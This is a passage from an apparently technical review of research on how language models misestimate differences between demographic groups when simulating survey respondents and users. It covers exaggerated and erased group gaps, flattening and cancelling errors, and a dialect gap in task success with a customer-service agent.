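Within each family, the more capable model had the higher index on both surveys. A developer therefore can't expect to fix the problem by paying for a more capable one, although four models are too few to say much about the trend.

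η² requires answers that form a scale, so the American medians rest on only three questions (happiness, gender roles and banks). Chen and colleagues also used Cramér's V, which covers every question because it treats answers as categories. It measures the association between group and answer from 0 to 1. Sonnet's median exceeded the human one by 0.152 on the American survey and 0.160 on the cross-cultural one. The interval excluded zero in 22 of 40 American comparisons and 23 of 32 cross-cultural ones. So the exaggeration doesn't come from how the researchers numbered the answers, though it is less widespread on this measure.

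### Larger gaps and wrong groups

Readers of a table of simulated groups will mostly look at the gaps between them, so Chen and colleagues also calculated the share of each group at the high end of the answer scale and subtracted the lowest group's share from the highest. On the American survey, Sonnet's median gap was 2.3 times the human gap, and the medians across the four models ranged from 1.3 to 4.1 times. On the cross-cultural survey, Sonnet's median was 2.5 times the human gap, and the range was 2.0 to 4.7 times.

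Sonnet's simulated answers also made the wrong group the most extreme in 50% of American comparisons and 72% of cross-cultural ones. Chen and colleagues counted a gap as invented if real groups differed by at most 10 percentage points and simulated groups by at least 25. Invented gaps appeared in 28% of cross-cultural comparisons for Sonnet and 41% for Haiku and Llama-3.3-70B. In one case, real groups with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, while the simulated groups differed by 74 points.

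These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because the human gaps come from the full surveys and the simulated ones from about 100 profiles per question. Small samples exaggerate gaps by chance. If 18% of Americans in each of seven political categories had great confidence in banks, the true gap would be zero, but in a sample of 14 people from each category, the highest and lowest shares would still differ by about 27 points on average. Small samples also inflate the index. For n people divided at random into k groups, η² averages (k − 1)/(n − 1), which is 6% for seven groups and 100 people. Several of the American medians in the table are no larger than that.

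Chance can't produce an η² of 67% or a 74-point gap from samples of this size, so the exaggeration is real in at least some cases. But chance could account for a good part of the smaller effects, and the study tested only how sample size affects the accuracy of individual predictions, not how it affects the gaps. A fairer comparison would apply the same calculation to 100 real answers per question.

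Another problem with the wrong-group rates is that the error rate from random guessing depends on the number of groups. A random guess would be wrong half the time for sex and 86% of the time for seven political categories. A wrong-group rate of 50% across a mixture of attributes is poor, but probably better than guessing.

### Studies in which simulated groups are too alike

Several other studies report the opposite error. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) simulated American respondents to a Pew Research Center survey on economic inequality and an international survey on national identity. Each prompt contained a person's demographic profile and eight of their answers to other questions. The study compared pairs of groups whose real answers differed by at least 5 points, which gave more than 1,200 comparisons in each survey.

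The models made the groups look more alike than they are. They kept differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but shrank or reversed differences in attitudes to government and inequality. The errors were worst for religious affiliation and ethnic origin, and they persisted in larger models.

But the differences that did appear came mainly from the demographic label in the prompt. Wang, Shan and Ku gave each simulated respondent a randomly chosen person's profile but kept the respondent's own earlier answers. They found more group differences when they sorted the results by the profile in the prompt than when they sorted them by the respondents' real groups. So a simulator can understate the gaps between groups and still base those gaps on the label. A developer who only checks whether the simulator reproduces well-known group differences won't notice this, because a model can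 pass that check by responding to the label alone.

In *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026), which tests models that process images as well as text, some differences between groups disappeared completely. Every persona preferred two-line subtitles. The personas reproduced none of seven differences between groups of real viewers. Across all 33 comparisons, correlations between simulated and human differences ranged from −0.17 to 0.23, and every interval included zero.

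Bhattacharyya and colleagues selected the pairs of groups that disagree most in real data on political opinions, moral dilemmas and the appeal of websites. They tested whether the pairs that disagreed more in the human data also disagreed more in the simulation. The correlations ranged from −0.37 to 0.30. Choosing only strongly divided pairs leaves a narrow range of disagreement to predict, which would weaken the correlation even for a fairly good simulator but wouldn't by itself make it negative.

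A small difference between simulated groups isn't always an error. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) had five models judge a doctor who either reported fraudulent billing or kept quiet about it. A difference of 15.7 years in the simulated judge's age changed the ratings by at most 0.22 points on a six-point scale, and usually by less than 0.10. Being a student made similarly little difference. The published human data don't include individual demographics, so nobody can tell from this study whether the models underestimated the effect of age or age really matters little here.

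### Errors in both directions within one study

Single studies find both errors, so the disagreement doesn't come only from differences between research groups. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies*, Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed short Instagram videos to 673 American adults and asked them to rate how emotional, dramatic and novel the videos were on a scale from 1 to 7. They then gave Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 Omni the same videos, along with each person's profile, and had the models predict that person's ratings.

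On one set of videos, younger and older participants gave similar ratings, but both models gave significantly higher ratings when playing younger people. Women gave higher ratings than men, but this gap was smaller in both models' ratings.

The two models also used the profiles differently. With the correct profiles, each model's agreement with the people it simulated was 0.14, compared with 0.29 between two real viewers of the same video. When Shrestha and colleagues shuffled the profiles among participants, Gemini's agreement fell to 0.02 but Qwen's fell only to 0.12, which suggests that Qwen's answers depended little on the viewer's profile.

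The pattern is even more varied when models play people who judge a piece of text. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini asked 23 models to rate offensiveness in online comments, politeness in work emails and intimacy in tweets, with and without a demographic profile. They compared the results with 43,402 ratings by 971 people. The gaps between groups, on a scale from 0 to 1, are calculated from the published average for each group. They are approximate because the groups did not all rate exactly the same texts. The simulated figures are for instruction-tuned models.

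| Judgment | Groups | Gap among people | Simulated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.106 |
| Offensiveness | Women minus men | −0.003 | +0.043 |
| Politeness | Black minus White | +0.029 | −0.048 |
| Politeness | Asian minus White | −0.026 | −0.022 |
| Intimacy | Black minus White | +0.043 | +0.047 |
| Intimacy | Women minus men | +0.029 | +0.014 |

The models exaggerated the racial gap in offensiveness by about half and produced a gap between women and men where none existed. They reversed the Black–White gap in politeness. For intimacy, they got the Black–White gap about right but halved the gender gap.

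On politeness, the models reproduced the gap between Asian and White raters almost exactly, but the Asian profile moved the level of their scores in the wrong direction, as Occhipinti and colleagues point out. Real Asian raters scored the emails below average, while the Asian profile raised the models' scores. The White profile raised them even more. Much of a profile's effect seems to have little to do with the particular group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) similarly reports that signalling that someone is Black changed models' responses in almost the same way as signalling that someone is White (a correlation of about 0.98). Changing the kind of signal, for example from a name to an explicit label, mattered more.

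Averaging over all groups hides these errors. For instruction-tuned models, adding a profile had almost no effect on average agreement with the group named, but it improved agreement with White people and men and reduced it with Black and Asian people and women, most of all on offensiveness. Larger models agreed better with people overall but gained no more from a profile than smaller ones did.

### An age gap that two models reverse

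*Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) comes closer to the outcomes a developer might want to estimate, because it concerns wellbeing and compares younger with older adults. It uses a European survey in which people said how often they lacked companionship, felt left out and felt isolated. In France, Italy, Poland and Sweden, adults aged 18–34 were lonelier than those aged 65 or over by between 0.89 and 1.30 points, on a scale from 3 to 9.

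The researchers told three models only the country, age group and date, and collected 150 answers for each combination. In Mistral Small 4's answers, older people were lonelier than younger people by 0.93 to 1.37 points in France, Italy and Poland, with almost no gap in Sweden. GPT-5.6 Terra, from OpenAI, reversed the gap in Italy and Poland and shrank it in the other two countries. DeepSeek V4 Flash got the direction of the gap right in all four countries.

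The two models that reversed gaps were fairly accurate about young adults but overestimated loneliness among older adults by about 0.6 to 2.0 points. This fits the stereotype of the lonely pensioner, although the study didn't test what caused the error.

DeepSeek's success is less impressive than it seems. Li and colleagues point out that the error in a gap is the error for one group minus the error for the other:

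error in the gap = error for older people − error for younger people

In France, DeepSeek underestimated loneliness by 0.66 points for older people and 0.71 points for younger people. Because these errors were similar, the simulated gap between the groups was −0.93, close to the real gap of −1.00. A developer relying on the simulation would, by luck, have estimated the gap fairly accurately while underestimating how lonely both groups were.

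### Grouped results in SimBench

SimBench tests simulation on a much larger scale. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 sets of human data and tested 45 models on how well they predicted the distribution of answers. In essence, the score is:

score = 100 × (1 − distance between model and people / distance between an even split and people)

A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model that does no better than assigning each answer the same probability scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

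For the grouped test, Hu and colleagues chose questions from five large surveys, selecting ones that demographic groups answer very differently. They scored five leading models twice on each question, once on simulating the general population and once on simulating a specific group. Naming a group lowered every model's average score, by 1.3 to 4.6 points. The drop was 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they are and 5.0 for political groups, but only 1.5 for age groups and 1.2 for gender.

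The score measures only distance from the human distribution, so it doesn't distinguish between a model that puts two groups too far apart and one that puts them too close together. It therefore doesn't establish that simulated age and gender groups are fairly safe to use. A small drop for gender could also hide errors that matter, since real gender gaps tend to be small and a small absolute error can double or reverse them.

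The same property helps explain why SimBench scores rise with model size while the stereotyping index does not fall. A larger model may predict the overall mix of answers better and still exaggerate the role of politics. Chen and colleagues found both accurate totals and a high stereotyping index in a single study.

In a test with predictions fixed in advance, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found that simulated respondents' answers showed which questions would divide real groups, and in which direction, for three of the four ways it grouped people. The simulated respondents also agreed with each other more than real respondents did. Predicting where groups differ would make a simulation useful for deciding which questions to ask real people, even if it got the size of the gaps wrong.

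### How flattening can raise the stereotyping index

Chen and colleagues present their result as the opposite of flattening, by which they mean washing out the differences between groups. In the sense used here, flattening is a loss of variety within a group, and it can raise the stereotyping index without any change in the gap between groups. Take two groups of equal size, with a gap d between their averages and the same standard deviation s within each. Each average lies d/2 from the overall average, so:

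η² = (d/2)² / ((d/2)² + s²)

The table starts with a plausible human population and changes the gap, the variety or both.

| Population | Gap (d) | Standard deviation within groups (s) | Share explained (η²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.4 | 1.0 | 3.8% |
| Simulation with less variety | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31% |
| Simulation with a larger gap | 1.6 | 1.0 | 39% |
| Simulation with less variety and a smaller gap | 0.2 | 0.1 | 50% |

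The first two simulations have similar stereotyping indices, but only one would mislead a developer about the size of the gap. The last has the highest index and would make a real disparity look half as large as it is. A high index shows that group membership predicts the answers too well, but a developer has to check the gap itself to see whether it is too large.

In the video study, Qwen's ratings had a standard deviation of 0.82, compared with 1.43 for people. If Qwen had exactly reproduced the gap in average ratings between two groups of people, group membership would have explained about three times as much of the variation in Qwen's ratings as in people's ratings.

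When answers are yes or no, a model can't reduce the variety within a group without changing the share who say yes, which can change the gap between groups. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another would say yes, so that group membership explains 1% of the variation in answers. If a model always gives each group's most common answer, everyone in the first group says yes and everyone in the second says no. The gap grows from 10 percentage points to 100, and group membership explains all of the variation.

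If the real shares saying yes are instead 70% and 55%, a model that always gives the typical member's answer will say yes for everyone in both groups, and the real gap of 15 points disappears. The model can therefore exaggerate one difference and erase another, depending only on whether the two majorities agree. Neither error requires a separate stereotype.

With the single-answer prompt, which produced all of Sonnet's gap and wrong-group figures, the model had to predict from the profile alone how a specific person would answer. The best prediction is the most common answer for that profile, so even a model with perfect knowledge of public opinion would have exaggerated the gaps. The probability format doesn't have this problem, and its medians were still positive, at 0.026 to 0.104 on the American survey, though the same doubts about sample size apply.

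The index may also miss some differences that the models erased. Two of the models have only 8 American pairs in the table, while the others have 12, probably because these two gave everyone the same answer to one of the three questions. η² can't be calculated when the answers don't vary.

The exaggeration seen with single-answer prompts also matters to developers who simulate users, because a simulated user takes one action at a time. When Chen and colleagues ran the same single-answer prompt twice on the American survey, Sonnet changed only 1.1% of its answers and Haiku 2.6%. A hundred runs with one simulated customer may therefore produce the typical reaction in nearly every run.

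The choice of questions probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. Wang, Shan and Ku counted only differences that exist among people, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues chose pairs that disagree strongly. These designs can show when a model shrinks or reverses a real gap, but not when it produces a gap that doesn't exist among people. Chen and colleagues included questions on which people barely differ, such as confidence in banks by political views, where almost any error makes the gap larger. The results are consistent with a model that roughly reproduces which groups differ but makes the differences too similar in size, so that small ones grow and many large ones shrink.

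The prompts in *Necessary for What?* also included eight earlier answers, which gave the model information beyond the demographic label. This may explain why its simulated groups were less caricatured than those simulated from demographics alone.

### Opinions and reactions to an assistant

Nearly all of these studies measure stated opinions, feelings or judgments, and none measures how people react to an assistant's replies to their own requests. Chen and colleagues note that their survey answers are not behaviour. Someone's politics may affect what they say about banks without affecting whether they can follow instructions for disputing a charge.

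Models also seem to simulate opinions better than actions. In SimBench, they did best on surveys of opinions and attitudes and worse on tasks in which people chose between risky options or decided a moral dilemma. The size of an exaggerated gap in a survey therefore doesn't reliably predict the error in a simulated success rate. That error could be larger, or the simulated gap between groups could vanish, as differences between personas did on the demanding tasks in *Two-Faced Social Agents*.

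Survey answers also correspond to only one column of the bank-charge example. An exaggerated gap in that column distorts the differential impact only if the gap is exaggerated by a different amount when the assistant gives the other response.

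## Estimating how the effect of a response differs between groups

Estimating differential impact takes two subtractions, first between responses within each group and then between groups, and each removes some of a simulator's errors. A simulator that portrays every older user as miserable may still correctly estimate whether a gentler reply helps older users more than younger ones, as long as it exaggerates older users' misery by the same amount under both replies.

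### Errors that cancel and errors that remain

Write Y(g,r) for the true mean outcome of group g under response r, and S(g,r) for the simulated mean. The simulator's error has two parts. One, a(g), is the same whichever response the group receives. The other, b(g,r), depends on both the group and the response:

S(g,r) = Y(g,r) + a(g) + b(g,r)

The simulated response effect for group g is then:

S(g,A) − S(g,B) = [Y(g,A) − Y(g,B)] + [b(g,A) − b(g,B)]

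The fixed error a(g) is in both simulated means, so it drops out. Subtracting the response effect for a second group, h, leaves:

error in differential impact = [b(g,A) − b(g,B)] − [b(h,A) − b(h,B)]

This second subtraction can also remove error. If an apology pleases simulated users of every age too much, and by the same excess, the response effect of apologising will be too large in both groups, but the differential impact will be correct.

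Surveys that ask each question under a single condition can't separate the two parts of the error. Separating them requires an experiment in which real people from each group receive each response. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) defines group bias as the gap between the effect a model implies for a group and the effect a randomised experiment finds, which is b(g,A) − b(g,B) in the notation above. The paper deals with statistical predictions rather than simulated users.

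Suppose an assistant can tell users bluntly or gently that their insurance claim will probably fail, and we measure their wellbeing afterwards on a scale from 1 to 7. In this invented case, the gentle reply raises wellbeing by 0.4 points relative to the blunt one, for both younger and older users. Two simulators simulate younger users accurately but older users inaccurately.

| Users | Blunt reply | Gentle reply | Response effect | Difference from younger users |
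|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, real and simulated | 5.6 | 6.0 | +0.4 | |
| Older, real | 5.3 | 5.7 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Older, first simulator | 4.3 | 4.7 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Older, second simulator | 4.9 | 6.1 | +1.2 | +0.8 |

The first simulator rates older users one point too low under both replies, but it correctly estimates that the gentler reply helps both groups equally. The second is never off by more than 0.4 points, and its average over the two replies is exactly right, but it wrongly estimates that the gentler reply helps older users three times as much as younger ones. A stereotype of older people as easily hurt and easily soothed would produce this error. A developer who checked the two simulators against real wellbeing scores would choose the second, even though only the first estimates the difference between groups correctly.

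### Scales with a top and a bottom

The fixed error cancels only if the inflated scores still fit on the scale. A third simulator might rate older users 1.5 points too high, which would put their scores at 6.8 and 7.2. Because the scale stops at 7, the second score can be at most 7.0. The response effect then shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2, and the gentler reply seems to help older users less than it does.

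Percentages can't go below 0 or above 100, and errors near either limit are seldom constant in percentage points. In the earlier bank-charge example, 60% of users aged 65 and over complete the dispute with response A (odds of 1.5) and 30% with response B (odds of 0.43). Suppose a simulator underestimates older people's competence, so that their simulated odds of success are a quarter of the true odds with either response. Their simulated success rates are then 27% and 10%. The response effect falls from 30 points to about 18, and the differential impact between the oldest and youngest groups falls from 20 points to about 8.

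An analyst who compared odds would see no problem, because response A multiplies the odds of success by 3.5 in both the real and the simulated data. So whether a caricature cancels out can depend on the unit in which the developer reports the result. Developers usually care about how many people get their money back, which is a reason to report percentage points. Measured that way, this caricature hides more than half of a real disparity.

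### Effects that are too large for everyone

The best-known evidence on simulated effects concerns whole populations. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.85 between the effects GPT-4 simulated and the real ones in the 70 experiments mentioned earlier. The journal version, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It also reports a strong correlation, but GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects. The correlations were lower in a second set of 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are very large experiments that test many interventions at once.

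GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the actual ones, according to Steve Bickley, an economist who wrote a commentary on the study. *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* (2026), an article in the German newspaper taz, points out that human forecasters overestimate effects too.

The two subtractions remove a constant error but not a multiplicative one. If a simulator doubles every effect in the bank-charge example, the differential impact between the oldest and youngest groups also doubles, from 20 points to 40. Doubling wouldn't create a disparity where none exists, but it would make a small one look serious.

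Bickley also reports that GPT-4 did broadly well across demographic groups, with some differences in accuracy that favoured white and Republican samples. This is reassuring about the effects within each group, but it says little about the differences between them. In the following invented case, three messages have these effects on younger and older people:

| Message | Younger, real | Older, real | Younger, simulated | Older, simulated |
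|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Second | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Third | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

Within each age group, the simulated and real effects have a correlation of 1, because the simulator correctly predicts which messages work best. But wherever the groups differ, it predicts the difference in the wrong direction. Real effects usually vary much more between messages than between groups, so a simulator can predict differences between messages very well and still be unable to predict differences between groups.

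### People and their simulated counterparts in five experiments

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the closest direct test of simulated differences in effect between groups. The study recruited 1,052 American adults, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each participant gave a two-hour interview to an AI interviewer, answered long surveys, and took part in five experiments. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, simulates each participant.

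The researchers had the model simulate each person using five different sets of information. Demographic simulation used only age, gender, race, political views and party. Persona simulation used a short paragraph the participant had written about themselves. The other three used survey answers, the interview transcript, or both.

The five experiments came from a project that repeated published studies. Park and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one condition in each experiment. The experiments covered how perceived intent affects judgements of harm, how people react emotionally to unfairness, what benefits people see in intervening in a conflict, whether people are more willing to harm someone they see as less than human, and how power affects trust. None involved an AI assistant, but they have the structure a developer needs, in which people see one of two versions of something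 and then react.

Park and colleagues express each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between the two conditions divided by the standard deviation. Among participants, d ranged from 0.04 to 0.90. Demographic simulation overestimated it by a median factor of 8.2, and even the combination of survey and interview overestimated it by a factor of 4.9. In the study of dehumanisation, participants showed no clear effect (d = 0.04), while demographic simulation produced a statistically significant one (d = 0.23). Persona simulation and the three richer kinds still ranked the effects by size roughly correctly, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.94, although a correlation over five experiments is a very rough measure.

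Because d divides by the standard deviation, flattening alone can inflate it, just as it can raise the stereotyping index. A factor of 8.2 therefore doesn't mean that the simulated participants' scores changed eight times as much. Park and colleagues attribute part of the improvement from richer prompts to better estimates of how much people's answers vary.

To compare groups, they split the sample into two groups in six ways: liberal or conservative, Democrat or Republican, women or men, white or non-white, under 45 or older, and with or without a bachelor's degree. Across five experiments, this gives 30 differences in d. In the table, a difference counts as reported if the simulation's 95% confidence interval for it excludes zero.

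| Information given to the model | Correlation with participants' differences | Right direction on participants' reliable differences | Differences reported, of 30 | Of these, not shown by participants | Median size relative to participants' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | −0.06 | 1 of 1 | 12 | 12 | 5.5 times |
| Persona | 0.01 | 1 of 2 | 10 | 9 | 2.7 times |
| Survey | 0.08 | 1 of 2 | 9 | 8 | 2.8 times |
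| Interview | 0.28 | 1 of 2 | 10 | 8 | 2.3 times |
| Survey and interview | 0.26 | 1 of 2 | 12 | 11 | 2.1 times |
| Survey and interview, with training | 0.43 | 2 of 2 | 6 | 5 | 0.7 times |
| Demographics, with training | 0.27 | 1 of 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.0 times |

Participants showed only two reliable differences between groups in 30 comparisons. The effect in the conflict experiment was 0.26 lower for women than for men, and the effect in the trust experiment was 0.25 higher for people with a degree. Chance alone would produce about 1.5 such results, so the participants may not have differed by group at all. Demographic simulation produced differences in 12 of the comparisons (40%), and participants showed none of them.

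Park and colleagues warn that their human samples may be too small to detect some real differences between groups. Comparing two groups under two conditions divides 1,052 people into four cells, which makes the confidence interval about twice as wide as the one for the overall effect. The intervals for both reliable differences extend about 0.25 either way. At that precision, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of around 0.35, and many differences that matter to a developer would be smaller.

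By itself, the correlation of −0.06 is also weak evidence against the simulator, because the samples are small. If most of the participants' 30 differences are due to chance, even a perfect simulator would correlate weakly with them.

The number of false reports is harder to dismiss. Each of the 12 differences was large enough to detect among 1,052 simulated people. If all 12 were real and exactly as large as in the simulation, a human sample of the same size would have had at least an even chance of detecting each one, and would have detected six or more on average. The human sample detected none. Some of the 12 may be real, but probably few are close to the size found in the simulation.

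Flattening may also explain part of this. If simulated older people give more uniform answers than simulated younger people, the same change in average scores produces a larger d for the older group. That part of the error would not appear if a developer compared average satisfaction scores.

Richer information about each person roughly halved the exaggeration but hardly reduced the number of false reports. The last two rows of the table come from an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, that Park and colleagues trained on other participants' answers to the same experiments. When given surveys and interviews, it was closer to the participants than any untrained simulation. Its correlation of 0.43 probably overstates its accuracy. The researchers trained the model on four fifths of the sample to predict the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth, so the predictions for the whole sample can reproduce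 chance patterns in that sample as well as real differences. A developer testing a new response also has no human answers to train on.

### Political groups and labels from an AI system

Differential impact is a statistical interaction, meaning that the size of an effect depends on another factor. Interactions seem harder to simulate than overall effects. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) cites work by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the published main effects in dozens of psychology experiments but only 46% to 63% of the interactions. Not all of those interactions were between a treatment and a demographic group.

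Hoq and Weninger's own experiment does involve groups, and its treatment is an AI system's output. In it, 522 participants rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Of these, 244 saw each headline with a credibility label from an AI system, ranging from "Inaccurate" to "Accurate", and the other 278 saw no labels. Three models then rated headlines in the role of each participant, using a description that included political affiliation and, where available, details such as age and gender.

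The results are in partial η², which is η² calculated after setting aside the variation that the other factors explain.

| Raters | Effect of the labels | Difference in that effect by political group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.002 | negligible |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 0.168 | 0.011 |

Gemma underestimated the overall effect of the labels and exaggerated how much it differed between liberals, moderates and conservatives. Llama, a very small model, exaggerated both. GPT-5.2 got the overall effect about right but missed the difference between groups. In the human data, that difference explains only 0.2% of the variation, so missing it matters little in this case, but a developer couldn't have known that from the simulation.

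GPT-5.2 reproduced how political groups judge headlines in general much better than Llama did. People rated headlines that favoured their own side about 0.50 points higher than headlines that favoured the other side, and the gap for GPT-5.2 was 0.43. Llama had no such gap, yet its simulated political groups differed more in their reactions to the labels than the real groups did. GPT-5.2 would have passed a test of whether a simulator reproduces differences between groups, and Llama would have failed it, but neither result would have shown the size of the error in differential impact.

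Hoq and Weninger also compared the change in ratings across 63 combinations of headline, political group and label. Simulated and human changes correlated at 0.86 for GPT-5.2, 0.85 for Gemma and 0.72 for Llama. As in the example of the three messages, such correlations can come mostly from predicting which headlines and labels change people's ratings, whatever their politics.

### Realistic answers and accurate effects

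Before release, a developer may have real users' reactions to the current response but none to the new one. The developer might check the simulator against those reactions and, if they match, trust it with the new response. Li and Ji (2026) tested this reasoning in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, using a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Each participant received either no intervention or one of 11, such as information about the scientific consensus. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and the number of trees participants earned by doing a tedious task, all on a scale from 0 to 100.

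Three inexpensive models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) simulated the participants from detailed profiles. Their answers were off by an average of 24.3 to 26.1 points per person, slightly more than those of two standard regression models (23.0 and 23.7). But the language models' estimates of the interventions' effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice as much as the regressions' estimates (4.3 to 4.4).

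Adding real answers from six similar people to the prompt gave the most realistic individual answers for all three models, but it increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude on the tree task, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A different prompt, which had the model first infer the person's values, beliefs and sense of duty, reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations. Its answers were not consistently more realistic, so a developer choosing by realism would have picked the first prompt instead.

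The groups in this study are mostly countries. Both prompts improved realism most in richer, better-connected countries, but the accuracy of the estimated effects again showed no matching pattern. Li and Ji conclude that equal realism for all groups would not make the estimated effects equally accurate.

They also found that differences between countries accounted for only 0.8% to 1.6% of the error in individual answers, but 11.8% to 16.1% of the error in effects. This is what one would expect if b(g,r) varies from country to country, which is the kind of error that doesn't cancel. However, some of the between-country error in effects may come from the human data. The experiment had about 80 people per condition in each country, and all 11 effects in a country use the same control group, so one unusual control group would shift all of them.

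Among people, the correlation between belief in climate change and effort on the tree task was only 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's simulations it was 0.39, and it was 0.75 when they used the prompt about values. If simulated actions follow simulated attitudes this closely in other settings, a model that caricatures older people's attitudes to technology could, as a result, also caricature how well they use it.

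### What the simulator assumes about the user

A stereotype about how a group reacts can cause errors that depend on both the group and the response. Such errors can also arise when the simulator has no such stereotype, because a prompt leaves most facts about the user unstated.

*Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a major attraction of simulated experiments. In a human trial, nobody can be both in the treatment group and in the control group. A simulator can take a profile x, run it with and without the treatment, and subtract one answer from the other:

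individual effect = f(treatment, x) − f(no treatment, x)

This does not resolve the problem, because x is not a complete person. A profile with an age and a gender specifies only those two facts, and the model may fill in the rest differently in each run.

Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, used grocery prices to demonstrate the problem. They asked GPT-4o-mini whether a shopper would buy each of 40 products at prices from zero to twice the normal one, and put similar questions to about 1,000 Americans. Demand among the Americans fell as the price rose, but simulated demand first rose and then fell, even when they left out the price of zero.

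To find out why, they had the model fill in facts that the prompt had not stated. When the product's price went up, the model also raised the price the shopper had supposedly paid last time, the price of competing products, and the number of days until the product expired. These assumptions are reasonable, since a high price in a real shop is usually related to other facts about the shop and the product. But they invalidate an experiment in which the researcher wants to change only the price.

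An assistant's response can carry information about the user in the same way. A slow, step-by-step explanation suggests that the user was confused, and a gentle tone suggests that the user was upset. A fair comparison would draw u, the unstated facts about the user, from the same distribution, P(u | g), under both responses. A simulator that infers u partly from the response draws it from P(u | g, r) instead, so the simulated effect combines the response's effect on the outcome with the effect of changing the simulated user.

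Gui and Toubia did not study differences between groups, but their argument extends to them easily. A demographic label distorts the estimated difference when it changes how much the model infers about the user from the response. For example, the model may take a step-by-step explanation to a 28-year-old as the assistant's normal style, but take the same explanation to a 74-year-old as evidence that the user was lost. The label does no harm merely by leading the model to assume that people of 74 have worse eyesight than people of 28. That assumption is right on average, and any exaggeration is the same under both responses, so the error largely cancels when they are compared.

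As an invented example, suppose confused users are 2 points less satisfied than others, whichever response they get. The step-by-step response raises the simulated share of confused users from 30% to 50% among older people and leaves it at 10% among younger people. The simulated effect on older users' satisfaction is then 0.4 points too low (0.2 × 2). A table by age would make step-by-step explanations appear to suit older people less well, even though the model was right about how confused and unconfused users each react.

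Adding details to the prompt helps to some extent. When Gui and Toubia gave the simulated shoppers demographic characteristics, the demand curves improved but did not match the human one. However, added details can also make simulated users consider things that real people would ignore. Someone buying yoghurt may never think about the price of the other brands, but a simulated shopper whose prompt lists those prices will take them into account. A developer who writes into the prompt that a 74-year-old user is not confused may similarly get a user whose every message is about not being confused.

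Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the experiment instead, although researchers normally avoid telling human participants. If the prompt explains that the price varies at random, the price gives the model no information about anything else. This improved the simulations for every model they tested. For an assistant, the prompt would explain that the response was chosen at random, so it is not evidence of the user's state of mind. The prompt need not mention that the developer intends to compare age groups, since that might lead the model to produce a difference.

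## Real group disparities that simulated conversations miss

As well as inventing differences between groups, a simulator can miss real ones by letting every simulated user succeed where some groups of real users fail. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having people and a language model carry out the same shopping tasks with the same AI agent, an assistant that can take actions such as changing an order.

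The tasks come from tau-Bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. In one task, the user has just bought a 500 ml water bottle and wants the 1,000 ml one instead. The agent looks up the order and changes the shop's database. A task counts as a success only if the database ends up in exactly the right state and the agent has told the user everything the task requires. Normally a language model plays the user. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the user, giving each person four tasks from a set of 18.

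### A gap between speakers of two dialects

The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). AAVE is a dialect with its own grammar, in which "He be doing too much" means that he always does too much. Each combination of dialect and age group had about 40 people, except AAVE speakers aged 55 and over, of whom the researchers found only 22. The table gives success rates (in percent) and calibration errors, which measure how far simulated results were from human ones.

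| Age | Success, Standard English | Success, AAVE | Gap in success | Calibration error, Standard English | Calibration error, AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2 | 41.0 | 8.2 | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2 | 39.9 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1 | 33.4 | 18.7 | 14.5 | 20.5 |
| All | 50.6 | 39.4 | 11.2 | 11.7 | 20.3 |

After adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard English (p < 0.001).

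The gap may grow with age, but this is less certain. The adjusted gap in log-odds was 0.67 at ages 35–54 and 1.24 at 55 and over, but judging from the published p-values, these differ by only about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. It seems clear that a table by age alone would have hidden the problem. Averaged over both dialects, the success rates for the three age groups are about 45%, 46% and 45%, because older speakers of Standard English did slightly better than younger ones while older AAVE speakers did worse.

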